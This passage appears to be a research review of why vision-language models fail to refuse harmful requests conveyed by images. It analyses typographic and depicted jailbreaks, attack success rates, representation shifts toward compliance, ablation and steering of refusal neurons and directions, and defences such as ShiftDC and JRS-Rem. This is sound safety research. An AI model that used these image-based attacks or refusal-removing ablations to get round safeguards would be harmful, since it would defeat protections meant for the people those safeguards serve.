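Researchers disagree about the layer at which visual and text representations align, partly because they measure different things. Wybitul and colleagues took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's hidden states pointed in a similar direction. They then told GPT-5 only the category and asked it to guess what the image showed. When they used layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the images for animals and activities, and about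 70% of those for seasons.

Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered. InternVL 3 8B did not show this drop on animals, so it may be specific to Gemma. The method also finds the best match an optimiser can produce, and that match might align with a word even where ordinary photographs do not. The apple and orange photographs partly address this concern, but they cover only two concepts.

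Shanbhag and colleagues argue for late integration. They conclude that PaliGemma-3B's 18-layer backbone processes the text first and retrieves visual information only near the end. Visual tokens changed little over the first ten layers, and attention to them peaked at layer 16. Copying their hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 barely altered the model's output, but doing the same with text states changed it drastically.

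The copying result could also mean that the text tokens had already absorbed the relevant image information by layer 15, so changing the visual tokens there made little difference. Consistent with this, copying the early states into the middle layers altered the output more. The attention figures also understate the image's role because they are per-token averages. In the earlier layers, a visual token received between 0.0002 and 0.0009 of the attention, compared with about 0.005 for a text token. But PaliGemma divides each image into 1,024 tokens, so at 0.0005 each they would receive about half of the total attention.

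Early alignment and late integration are compatible, because a visual token can hold a word-like description from the first layer while text tokens make little use of it until later. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) suggests why the description might appear so early. It reports that in separately trained vision and language networks, later vision layers best match later language layers. This fits Krojer and colleagues' evidence that visual tokens enter the backbone already partway through the processing that words undergo.

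This timing could matter for refusal if the layers that detect harm come before those that read the image. Shanbhag and colleagues cite a similar failure with factual questions, where VLMs identify what an image shows too late for the early layers to recall facts about it. But Qwen3-VL-8B refuses nearly all typographic requests, even though the heads it needs to transcribe words are mostly in late layers. Either its refusal mechanism still responds that late, or other heads pass the request on earlier.

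### Attention to the dangerous part of the image

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) argues that VLMs fail to refuse because they attend too little to the dangerous part of the image. In the experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked how to make the item in the image, using 100 pictures of harmless objects, such as chairs, and 100 of dangerous ones, such as firearms and explosives. Only the picture determines whether the model should refuse, so the comparison is fairer than the one in *HiddenDetect*, where harmful and harmless requests also differed in style.

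The researchers scored each visual token by the strongest attention it received from any text token, averaged over the three heads with the strongest attention. In their examples, dangerous objects received little attention. When the same model received a written request about a bomb, it attended strongly to the word "bomb" and refused.

They also measured how well the hidden states at the last token separated dangerous from harmless objects. Their measure was the Fisher discriminant ratio, which for a single number is:

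F = (μ_s − μ_u)² / (σ_s² + σ_u²)

Here, μ_s and μ_u are the averages for the safe and unsafe groups, and σ_s² and σ_u² are their variances. Two groups with averages of 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1, have a ratio of 2. If both variances rise to 8, the ratio falls to 0.25. The full version uses vectors and covariance matrices instead of single numbers.

The ratio was low across the layers. Adding an instruction to refuse unsafe questions did not raise it. Adding LLaVA's own one-sentence description of the image did, and adding both raised it further.

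The absolute values mean little because 200 pictures are far too few to estimate how the 4,096 components of LLaVA's hidden state vary together, so the result depends heavily on a small constant that makes the calculation possible. The differences between prompts are more trustworthy. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with a second set of objects and with *FigStep* images paired with harmless versions, such as steps for making pizza dough.

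The description also changed how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely. The table shows its attack success rate (ASR), scored by MD-Judge, on *FigStep*, *MM-SafetyBench* and SPA-VL, a set of harmful questions about images.

| Input | SPA-VL | *FigStep* | *MM-SafetyBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 47.2% | 59.3% | 40.1% |
| With *FigStep*'s safety prompt | 32.4% | 52.0% | 26.8% |
| With another safety prompt and a description of the image | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

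The two safety prompts are worded differently, so the description may not account for the whole difference between the last two rows. But the drop on *FigStep*, from 52.0% to 2.8%, is so large that the description probably matters a lot.

Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger attention to the image. But a description that mentions "illegal underground drug manufacturing equipment", as one of their examples does, also puts the harm into text, as the caption did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. When Park and colleagues kept the description and removed the image, the hidden states separated less well, so the image contributed to the separation, but this doesn't establish that the extra attention caused the refusals.

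Low attention to a gun's visual tokens doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the gun, because other tokens may carry the information. Feucht and colleagues note that general information about an image can be stored in arbitrary visual tokens. A cleaner test would force attention onto the dangerous object without adding any words, as they did with the bird's wing, and count the refusals.

### Do typographic requests benefit from becoming words?

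Models refuse typographic requests more often than depicted ones, but probably not simply because the backbone turns lettering into something like text, which the existing refusal mechanism can handle, and leaves scenes purely visual. Both forms can align with written language in early layers. Feucht and colleagues found that the same heads put both lettering and objects into words, and that objects already decode into words at layer 0. Wybitul and colleagues optimised images to match a word and found that, from layer 1 onwards, some depicted the concept and others spelled it out.

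Typographic requests probably have an advantage because they are complete, rather than because only lettering becomes word-like. Even if a picture gives the backbone the word "gun", the model must still combine it with a neutral instruction to work out what the user wants. A one-sentence description had a large effect in Park and colleagues' experiment, which fits this explanation, although they also added a safety prompt.

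However, showing a harmful request as text in an image does not guarantee that the refusal mechanism will respond to it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hidden states separated harmful from harmless *FigStep* images poorly until the researchers added a description. Even in a newer model, reading the words may not be enough to trigger refusal, since Qwen3.5-9B refused to act on the text in images but answered most harmless questions that accompanied the same text.

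Refusal may not depend on the heads that read words, either. When Feucht and colleagues disabled these heads in Qwen3-VL-2B, the model answered yes-or-no questions about images as well as before, but did somewhat worse on other questions. Judging whether a request is harmful may be closer to answering a yes-or-no question than to transcribing a word.

The tractor experiment suggests a more direct test. Researchers could show Qwen3-VL-8B the tractor image, ask how to make the item in it, and replace "tractor" in the hidden states with either "revolver" or the name of a harmless object. If the model refused only after the revolver edit, word-like content in the visual tokens would be enough to trigger refusal. Its failures on real photographs of weapons would then need a different explanation.

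## Does the model fail to recognise the harm, or recognise it and comply?

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that a VLM answers a harmful request because it misjudges the request as harmless. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. Both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and read its hidden states at the last input token. Their conclusions differ in good part because Zou and colleagues used neutral instructions that only the image makes harmful, whereas Wei and colleagues mostly used written requests that are harmful with or without an image.

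### The shift towards harmless text

Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from *MM-SafetyBench* and 160 ordinary ones from LLaVA's training data. Each request came in three image formats: a picture, printed words, or both. They also made a text version of every input by replacing the image with a caption written by a VLM.

Researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's components, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, the probe trained on text versions of the requests was about 90% accurate. A probe trained on the image versions was only about 65% accurate. When tested on images, the text probe labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

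The 65% is well below the near-perfect separation that Jiang and colleagues found on *MM-SafetyBench* with a later LLaVA model, probably partly because Zou and colleagues gave harmless requests the same image formats as harmful ones, so the probe could not rely on the format. The probe also had only 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to fit about 4,000 weights. The text probe was trained on equally few examples, so the drop from text to images is probably real, but a larger training set might have raised the 65%.

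Zou and colleagues then measured two vectors at each layer:

s = (mean hidden state on harmless text) − (mean hidden state on harmful text)

m = (hidden state with the image) − (hidden state with the caption)

The vector s points from harmful to harmless, the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Zou and colleagues call the part of m along s the safety-relevant shift, and they treat the rest, which is perpendicular to s, as ordinary visual information.

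The cosine similarity between the average m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Adding a blank image to harmful text also moved the hidden states towards the harmless side, so having an image at all causes some of the shift.

Zou and colleagues conclude that images make the models overestimate how safe a request is. But the representation at the last token also reflects what the model is about to do. Since the model answers harmless text, a harmful request that it is about to answer should resemble harmless text at that token, even if the model has recognised the harm.

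### What the correction restores

Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the safety-relevant part of the shift while the model runs:

h′ = h − (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

Let c be the hidden state for the captioned version, so that m = h − c. Taking the dot product of h′ with s then gives:

h′ · s = h · s − (h − c) · s = c · s

The corrected hidden state therefore has exactly the same position along s as the caption's. ShiftDC runs the caption through the model separately and copies over how harmful the text version looked, rather than amplifying a harm signal that the image produced.

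The published averages for *MM-SafetyBench* hide most of the effect because they include five categories, such as legal and financial advice, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered most requests even when they were given as text. The table averages the attack success rate (ASR) over the other eight. Zou and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Image format | No correction | Caption instead of image | ShiftDC |
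|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 17.7% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Printed words | 52.7% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Both | 53.3% | 18.8% | 10.3% |

Replacing the image with a caption produced most of the improvement, so much of ShiftDC's benefit may come from describing the harm in text. But ShiftDC keeps the image and did somewhat better than captioning in every format. The backbone's refusal mechanism evidently still works with an image present, as long as the hidden state is where harmful text would put it.

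The uncorrected figures also fit the theory less well than they might. The harmful written questions had an attack success rate of 22.5% with no image, so adding a picture made the model answer more often only when the picture contained printed words.

### Harmful text that stays distinguishable

Wei and colleagues object to testing recognition with requests of this kind. If a test changes "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" to "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" and adds a picture, the model may comply because of the new wording rather than the image. Some harms, such as fraud or privacy violations, are also hard to infer from a picture, in which case the model has nothing to recognise.

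They therefore kept the harmful wording and added an image. They report that on the HADES benchmark, even a blank image raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. The request still contained every harmful word, so missing information can't explain the rise. The size of the effect depends on the model, though. Across the ten newer VLMs that Li and colleagues tested, a blank image hardly changed the average refusal rate for harmful text.

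Wei and colleagues tested whether the model still recognised the harm by comparing hidden states for 3,000 harmless inputs and 7,290 harmful ones. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first direction separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the second separated harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. The researchers infer that the image moves a request into a distinct state in which the model recognises the harm but does not refuse.

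The harmful requests contain harmful words, so their separation from harmless requests is weak evidence that the model recognises harm in a picture. The harmless inputs also came from LLaVA's own training data, while the harmful ones came from two safety benchmarks, so a probe could learn to tell the sources apart without detecting harm.

Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial share of the harmful answers. They identified the warnings with a list of phrases that includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless advice. Some of the warnings are genuine. In one published example, LLaVA explains how to break into a device and then adds that hacking is illegal. But a warning at the end of an answer doesn't establish that the model had recognised the harm before it started writing, because it may have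 reacted to its own text.

### Removing the jailbreak-related shift

To isolate the part of the image's effect that matters for refusal, Wei and colleagues defined a direction d that points from refused to answered requests:

d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

Here, the two μ terms are average hidden states for harmful requests with images. Let h be the hidden state with the image and h_t the hidden state for the same written text without it. The jailbreak-related shift is then:

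q = (h − h_t) · d

This shift was larger for answered requests than for refused ones and close to zero for harmless ones. Some of that gap follows from the definition of d, which points towards the answered requests used to build it. More impressively, projections onto a direction estimated from such data also separated refused from answered requests when the harm was only in the image, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and late layers.

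In another experiment, they covered HADES pictures with varying amounts of noise. The more of the harmful picture remained visible, the larger the shift became and the more often LLaVA answered. If the refusal mechanism responded to harm in the picture, LLaVA should have answered less often as more of the picture became visible. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a harmful picture likewise made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less likely to refuse a harmful written request. A relevant picture may make the model more likely to answer by giving it something concrete to write about, but neither study tests this.

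Their defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts the shift whenever its share of the total change, q / ‖h − h_t‖, exceeds 0.2:

h′ = h − q d

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on *MM-SafetyBench* before and after the correction, using images that combined a picture with printed words. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three judges said it was.

| Model | Harmful text, before | After | Harm only in the image, before | After |
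|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4% | 11.7% | 67.2% | 19.1% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 73.1% | 5.1% | 62.3% | 12.9% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 73.1% | 5.7% | 47.7% | 12.6% |

The correction had almost no effect on LLaVA's scores on three tests of ordinary visual ability. In the reverse test, pushing hidden states along d made LLaVA answer 67.7% to 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused. So the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

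This is good evidence for the second explanation when the harm is in the text. The same algebra as for ShiftDC gives h′ · d = h_t · d, so the correction returns the hidden state to its text-only position along d. If the model would refuse the written request without the image, that position favours refusal.

The last column is harder to explain. The text without the image is something like "demonstrate how to perform this activity", which contains no harm, so it is unclear why returning to its position should cause a refusal. The rest of the hidden state might still carry information about the harm in the image. Or the model might respond to an instruction with a missing image much as it does to a harmful one. Joad and colleagues found that steering towards declining incomplete questions also increased refusals of harmful ones. Applying the correction to instructions of the same form paired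 with a harmless image, such as somebody baking bread, would help to distinguish these explanations, which the tests of ordinary visual ability don't do.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Both explanations could be partly right, because Zhao and colleagues found that text-only models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. When those models answered a harmful request, the hidden state at the end of the prompt mostly resembled that of a harmless request, even though the hidden state a few tokens earlier had encoded the harm.

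The harmfulness and refusal signals also lie along different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, steering along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. So recognising harm can lead to refusal, but refusal is a separate step that can fail.

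Zou and colleagues built s from categories of harm that the backbone usually refuses in text. Harm and refusal almost always occur together in those examples, so s could represent "about to answer" as easily as "harmless". If so, the shift towards safety that Zou and colleagues found may be largely the same as the shift towards compliance that Wei and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about text jailbreaks, which may resemble harmless prompts at the last token only because the model accepts both.

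Two of Zou and colleagues' results are harder to reinterpret this way. The probe that scored 65% was trained directly on image inputs, so it should have found a clear linear harm signal at the last token if there was one. When they asked the models whether each request was harmful, ShiftDC raised accuracy to about the level for text with few extra false alarms, so the models must have recognised more of the harmful requests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, steering along a pure refusal direction generally didn't change the model's answer to such a question. It therefore seems likely that the models misjudged some requests whose harm was in the image, although ShiftDC's improvement may have come from the caption.

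Even in text, the harm signal is sometimes lost. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and tested it on harmful requests that the models had accepted. It caught 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Optimised strings and jailbreak templates often suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, whereas persuasive rewording sometimes led the model to represent the request internally as harmless.

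Images could plausibly work in both ways. A blank image beside an explicit request resembles an optimised string because it reduces refusal without adding to the meaning. A request depicted in an image is more like a reworded one, because the model has to infer the harm.

The gap between the harmfulness and refusal signals may also depend on the layer. *HARC* (2026), another text-only study, finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and that five model families show a similar structure. For video, *V-DEAL* concludes that weak understanding does not fully explain unsafe answers and that models probably fail to turn recognised risk into a strong enough refusal signal. Measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token for the same requests would test this directly, but none of the work on images or video does so.

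### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A probe is an outside classifier, so it can extract information from a hidden state that the model's own later layers don't use. Suppose a hidden state has two components, one that is high for harmful requests and one that drives refusal. If the later layers ignore the first component, a probe can detect harm perfectly from it, but changing it would not affect the answer.

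*Compositional Unalignment* found a similar result in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers first trained the model to refuse requests where a harmless image and harmless text combine into something dangerous, such as a picture of a fire and a question about where to warm one's hands. They used nine methods to find directions that distinguish these requests from harmless ones, and four of the methods separated the two groups perfectly. But removing the directions those four methods found lowered the share of safe responses by only 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, less than the 10.5 points for random directions. Removing larger sets of directions sometimes had a bigger effect, but mostly because the model stopped producing coherent text.

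The test used only 80 held-out inputs, and even random directions separated them better than chance, so the perfect scores may partly reflect easy examples. The model may also store the same information elsewhere, in which case removing one copy would change little. This model also refused most of the dangerous requests, so it isn't an example of recognising harm and then complying. Still, the result shows that a direction can detect harm extremely well without controlling refusal, which is a problem for any argument that infers what the model "knows" directly from Wei and colleagues' probes.

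A linear probe can miss information that the model stores at another token or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect, so Zou and colleagues' 65% result doesn't prove that LLaVA failed to recognise the harm.

### Do images move inputs towards refusal or away from it?

Zou and colleagues found that images move harmful requests away from refusal, and D'Incà and colleagues found that images lie along the refusal direction, but the two studies measured different things.

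| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change from the captioned version | Position relative to zero |
| Direction built from | Harmful and harmless text versions | Refused and accepted text prompts |
| User's request | An instruction that the image completes | A caption for the image |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B, InternVL 3.5 8B |
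| Layer plotted | 15 | One chosen layer of Gemma 3 |

The first row matters most because an image can have a positive projection onto the refusal direction and still lie further from refusal than the same content in text. *V-DEAL* reports both in MiniCPM-V-4.5. The average projection for harmful video is positive, as in D'Incà and colleagues' results, but well below that of harmful text, as Zou and colleagues would expect. Even harmless text has a positive projection in this model, so the model doesn't start refusing at zero.

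Wei and colleagues use a third baseline, the written text with no image or caption. They find that adding the image to harmful text moves the requests the model answers away from refusal, the same direction Zou and colleagues found.

Some of the conflict may also come from a real difference between models. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a blank canvas made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer more harmful requests, but made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more harmless requests that looked toxic. Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, and D'Incà and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B. An image might therefore make LLaVA-1.5 less likely to refuse and Qwen3-VL more likely to, even when both are measured against the same baseline.

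## Do text and images use the same safety neurons and features?

Li and colleagues tested whether refusals of images depend on the mechanism that refuses text by disabling individual neurons in ten VLMs. Disabling the neurons that support text refusals also removed about 30% of refusals of requests depicted in images, so images probably use part of the text mechanism. A matching search for neurons that support image refusals found very few, and those few had no consistent effect on new images.

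### How the search works

Li and colleagues searched roughly a million neurons per model for safety neurons, which are those that make the model refuse harmful inputs measurably less often when neutralised. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, either in its feed-forward network or in its attention output.

The researchers first trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. They used the probes and how much each neuron differed between the two groups to select about 2,000 neurons per model, then tested up to 500 of the highest-ranked.

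To test whether each of these neurons influences refusal, they replaced its value with its average on harmless inputs while the model processed 250 harmful requests. They preferred this to setting the neuron to zero because zeroing can push the network into a state it never normally reaches. They then measured how much the replacement lowered the combined probability of the first tokens of stock refusals.

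Changing any neuron might disturb the answer slightly, so they made the same replacement in 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool. Each candidate's score was:

Z = (candidate's average drop − controls' average drop) / controls' standard deviation

They confirmed a neuron if its score was still significant after a correction for testing hundreds of candidates.

One search isn't enough, because other neurons can compensate when some are suppressed. The researchers therefore held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search twice. Over the three rounds, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They found 64, 29 and 30 in Gemma-4-31B, so a fourth round would probably have found more.

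The text search used 900 harmful requests and 900 ordinary instructions. The image search used 2,417 harmful pictures and the same number of harmless ones, all paired with the neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity.

### What happens when the neurons are neutralised

The text search confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Most were in the middle layers, in the feed-forward gates, which control how much of other units' output passes through. The image search confirmed at most nine, though it covered one more type of component.

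The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, after the researchers neutralised each set. The figures for direct harmful requests are averages over eight image conditions, one of which had no image.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Direct requests, text set neutralised | Depicted requests, text set neutralised | Depicted requests, visual set neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
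| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
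| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | +0.2 | – |

On average, neutralising the text set lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by 43 points and of depicted requests by 20. Neutralising the visual set raised refusal of depicted requests in six models and lowered it in two. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the text set's effect, because scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results.

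The comparison is uneven, though, because the text set averages 88 neurons and the visual set only four. Neutralising more neurons should have a larger effect, so it would be fairer to compare the visual set with an equal number of the strongest text neurons.

The two models with no visual neurons refused harmful pictures at very different rates. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of those used in the search, by keyword count, yet none of its neurons passed the test. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7%, so there were few refusals to trace to neurons.

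Some visual neurons affected refusal for pictures like those used to find them. Neutralising the only one found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut refusal by 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collections, but didn't lower refusal of the depicted requests in the main evaluation. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the search images. That is plausible, since one collection, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures.

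### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues conclude that visual safety is diffuse, meaning that it isn't concentrated in a few neurons. To support this, they found the k directions at one layer that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and ablated them all at once.

As the number of directions (k) increased, the effect on text refusals levelled off at about five, while the effect on image refusals kept growing up to fifty. The table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model with published results for random directions.

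| Directions removed | Text, best-separating | Text, random | Images, best-separating | Images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These numbers are weak evidence for the contrast. The text effect levels off close to zero, since removing even a hundred directions lowers refusal by only seven points. Arditi and colleagues greatly reduced text refusals in other models by removing one direction at every layer. The analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore probably missed most of what produces its text refusals. If so, it can't show how many directions those refusals depend on. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is a better example of concentration, because removing five directions cut its text refusals by 48 points and removing fifty cut them by 52.

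For images, a single direction lowered refusal by 30 points, 25 more than a random direction did, so image refusal does not seem to be spread across many directions. Fifty directions lowered it by 53 points, but this was only 28 more than random directions did. Almost any disturbance seems to weaken image refusal in this model.

The image effect also grew by 9 to 35 points between five and fifty directions in the three other models where the researchers could measure it. Without results for random directions, it is unclear how much of that growth is related to safety. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the text effect rose from 3 to 8 points, a proportionally larger increase than the image effect's rise from 13 to 22.

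Another problem is that this analysis counts refusals by keyword. When Li and colleagues neutralised the text neurons, some models mainly lost their stock refusal phrases but still declined in other words. On one set of written requests, the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate was only 9% as large when GPT-4o judged the responses as when refusals were counted by keyword. The neuron results in the earlier table use GPT-4o's judgement, so they avoid this problem, but the direction results could partly reflect a change of phrasing.

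Even if images do need more directions than text, the reason might not be related to safety. Images may vary in more ways than sentences, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can't separate the two explanations.

### Do image refusals pass through the text neurons?

Models may instead have no separate refusal mechanism for images, and the refusals that images do trigger may pass through the text mechanism. The image search seems to count against this, because it should have found many of the text neurons again if they also supported image refusals.

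However, it could have missed them. The ranking compares harmful pictures with harmless ones from different collections, so neurons that respond to the pictures' content or style could have taken many of the 500 places. Whether a neuron passes the threshold also depends on how much the effects of replacing control neurons vary. Suppose replacing a neuron lowers the refusal probability by 2 points on average, while replacing the controls has no average effect. If the controls' standard deviation is 0.2 points, Z is 10 and the neuron passes easily, but if it is 1 point, Z is only 2, which would probably fail the correction. Random directions disturbed image refusals far more than text refusals in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so replacing control neurons may have done so too.

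The ablations are better evidence for the alternative, at least in the four models that refuse depicted requests most reliably. In these models, the text neurons matter at least as much for refusing depicted requests as for refusing direct ones. Qwen3.5-9B lost 35% of its refusals of depicted requests but only 8% of its refusals of direct ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B lost 16% to 30% of their refusals of depicted requests and 11% to 28% of their refusals of direct ones.

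Other models fit the alternative less well. Neutralising the text neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B cut refusal of direct requests from 93% to 6%, but refusal of depicted requests fell only from 56% to 30%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal fell from 85% to 13% for direct requests and from 62% to 38% for depicted ones. Something besides these text neurons must account for the remaining refusals.

That something could be a visual refusal mechanism, or the model could be failing to answer rather than refusing. The judge counts generic non-answers as refusals, and a model that can't make sense of a picture may give a non-answer whether or not the picture is harmful. Repeating the ablation with harmless pictures and the same instruction would help distinguish the two explanations.

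Li and colleagues could also have missed a visual mechanism, because they read neurons only at the last input token and only in the backbone. Their search would not have found a safeguard in the vision encoder or projector, or one that works through the pattern of attention between tokens. Their ablations also don't cover typographic requests, which would be the most natural place to look for a shared mechanism because models refuse them almost as often as plain-text requests.

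### Larger components and separate corrections

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) disabled whole layers instead of single neurons. Unsafe answers increased most when they disabled layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. These layers must therefore have been helping the models to refuse, although the paper describes them as pathways for unsafe behaviour.

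Within those layers, the feed-forward networks mattered more than attention. The supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* reports results for Qwen2.5-VL on requests involving physical harm. Disabling the feed-forward networks raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 17 to 27 points in every format, from plain text to pictures with printed words, while making attention uniform raised it by 1 to 9 points. The text neurons are also in middle-layer feed-forward networks, which suggests that text and images depend on the same stage of processing. But each feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons, so text and images could still depend on different ones.

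Fu and colleagues then built separate corrections from visual tokens and text tokens. For each kind of token, they looked for directions u along which hidden activity varies much more during successful attacks than on harmless inputs:

C_m u = λ C_b u

Here, C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices for attacks and harmless inputs, and λ is the ratio of the two variances along u. They selected the 256 directions with the highest ratios and suppressed activity along them.

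On *MM-SafetyBench*, Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate fell from 36.3% to 26.7% with the text correction alone, to 17.5% with the visual correction alone, and to 8.7% with both. Using random directions instead left it at 36.1%, so the choice of directions matters. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are less reliable because the paper gives two starting values for the same model and benchmark, 45.7% and 22.0%.

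The two corrections do not show that the model has two refusal mechanisms, because the modality shift would probably make directions computed from visual and text tokens differ even if one mechanism handled both. The method also centres each group on its own average before comparing variances. If attacks average 10 along some direction and harmless inputs average 0, with equal spread, the direction separates the groups well. But the ratio of their variances is 1, so the method would not select it. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is this kind of difference of averages. The 256 directions may therefore reflect variation among attacks more than the model's refusal of them.

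### Refusal features in sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units for comparing text with images. A sparse autoencoder offers different units by approximating a hidden state h as a combination of a few features from a large trained dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, aⱼ is that feature's strength (zero for most features on any given input), and b is a constant vector. If harmful text and harmful images triggered the same refusal features, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism, especially if switching those features off stopped both kinds of refusal.

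Research on text has identified candidate features for this test. Joad and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B and ranked the features by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They kept the top 1,000 for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists.

The most prominent shared features concern topics such as illicit content and disinformation. Others belong to particular kinds of refusal, such as declining to transcribe audio. The size of the shared core is uncertain because the researchers built their categories from as few as 32 prompts per side, so many of the thousand entries in each list may reflect a difference of only one or two prompts. The causal evidence is more convincing, since steering Gemma along an average of the top features for safety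 refusals made it refuse every test prompt, both harmful and harmless.

A text-only language model may have learned to decline requests involving pictures or audio because it couldn't process them. If the model keeps the specialised features behind these refusals when it becomes the backbone of a vision-language model, they might respond to any image. Testing whether a refusal feature responds to harm in images would therefore require harmless images for comparison.

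The dictionaries were also trained on text, so they may not describe visual tokens accurately. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, using VLMs built on frozen Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B language models. The text dictionaries reconstructed visual tokens poorly until the last layers in the Gemma models and at every layer in Llama. If a text feature does not activate on an ordinary VLM's visual tokens, this may therefore reflect the dictionary's limits more than how the model processes the image.

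To fix this, the researchers trained the projector with an additional penalty for visual tokens that the text dictionaries reconstruct badly. The dictionaries then fitted visual tokens from the first layer onwards. The researchers also took the tokens covering an object in each of 100 photographs and added a text feature for a different object. In 59 cases, the model described the new object instead of the original and didn't invent other details. With a projector trained without the penalty, this happened in 3 cases. In one example, adding a feature for danger to the tokens covering a dog changed the model's answer from yes to no when asked whether the dog was safe to approach.

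So text features can influence how a model interprets a picture, including whether the picture seems dangerous. But Kravets and colleagues did not test refusal features. Their result also depends on a specially trained projector, so it doesn't show that ordinary VLMs use text features for images in the same way.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the text-only limitation by building a dictionary from images and captions together. They collected examples of about 15,000 concepts, computed a direction for each and used them as the starting point for a sparse autoencoder. After a stronger model sorted the concepts into desirable and undesirable, they suppressed features close to the undesirable ones and strengthened those close to the desirable ones. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety score on *MM-SafetyBench* from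 0.65 to 0.98, with Qwen3Guard as the judge.

The result is impressive as a way to control a model, but it provides little evidence about whether text and images share refusal features. Each concept direction combines a picture with its caption, so we can't separate the picture's contribution from the caption's. The features represent concepts in the content, and the score measures safe responses rather than refusals.

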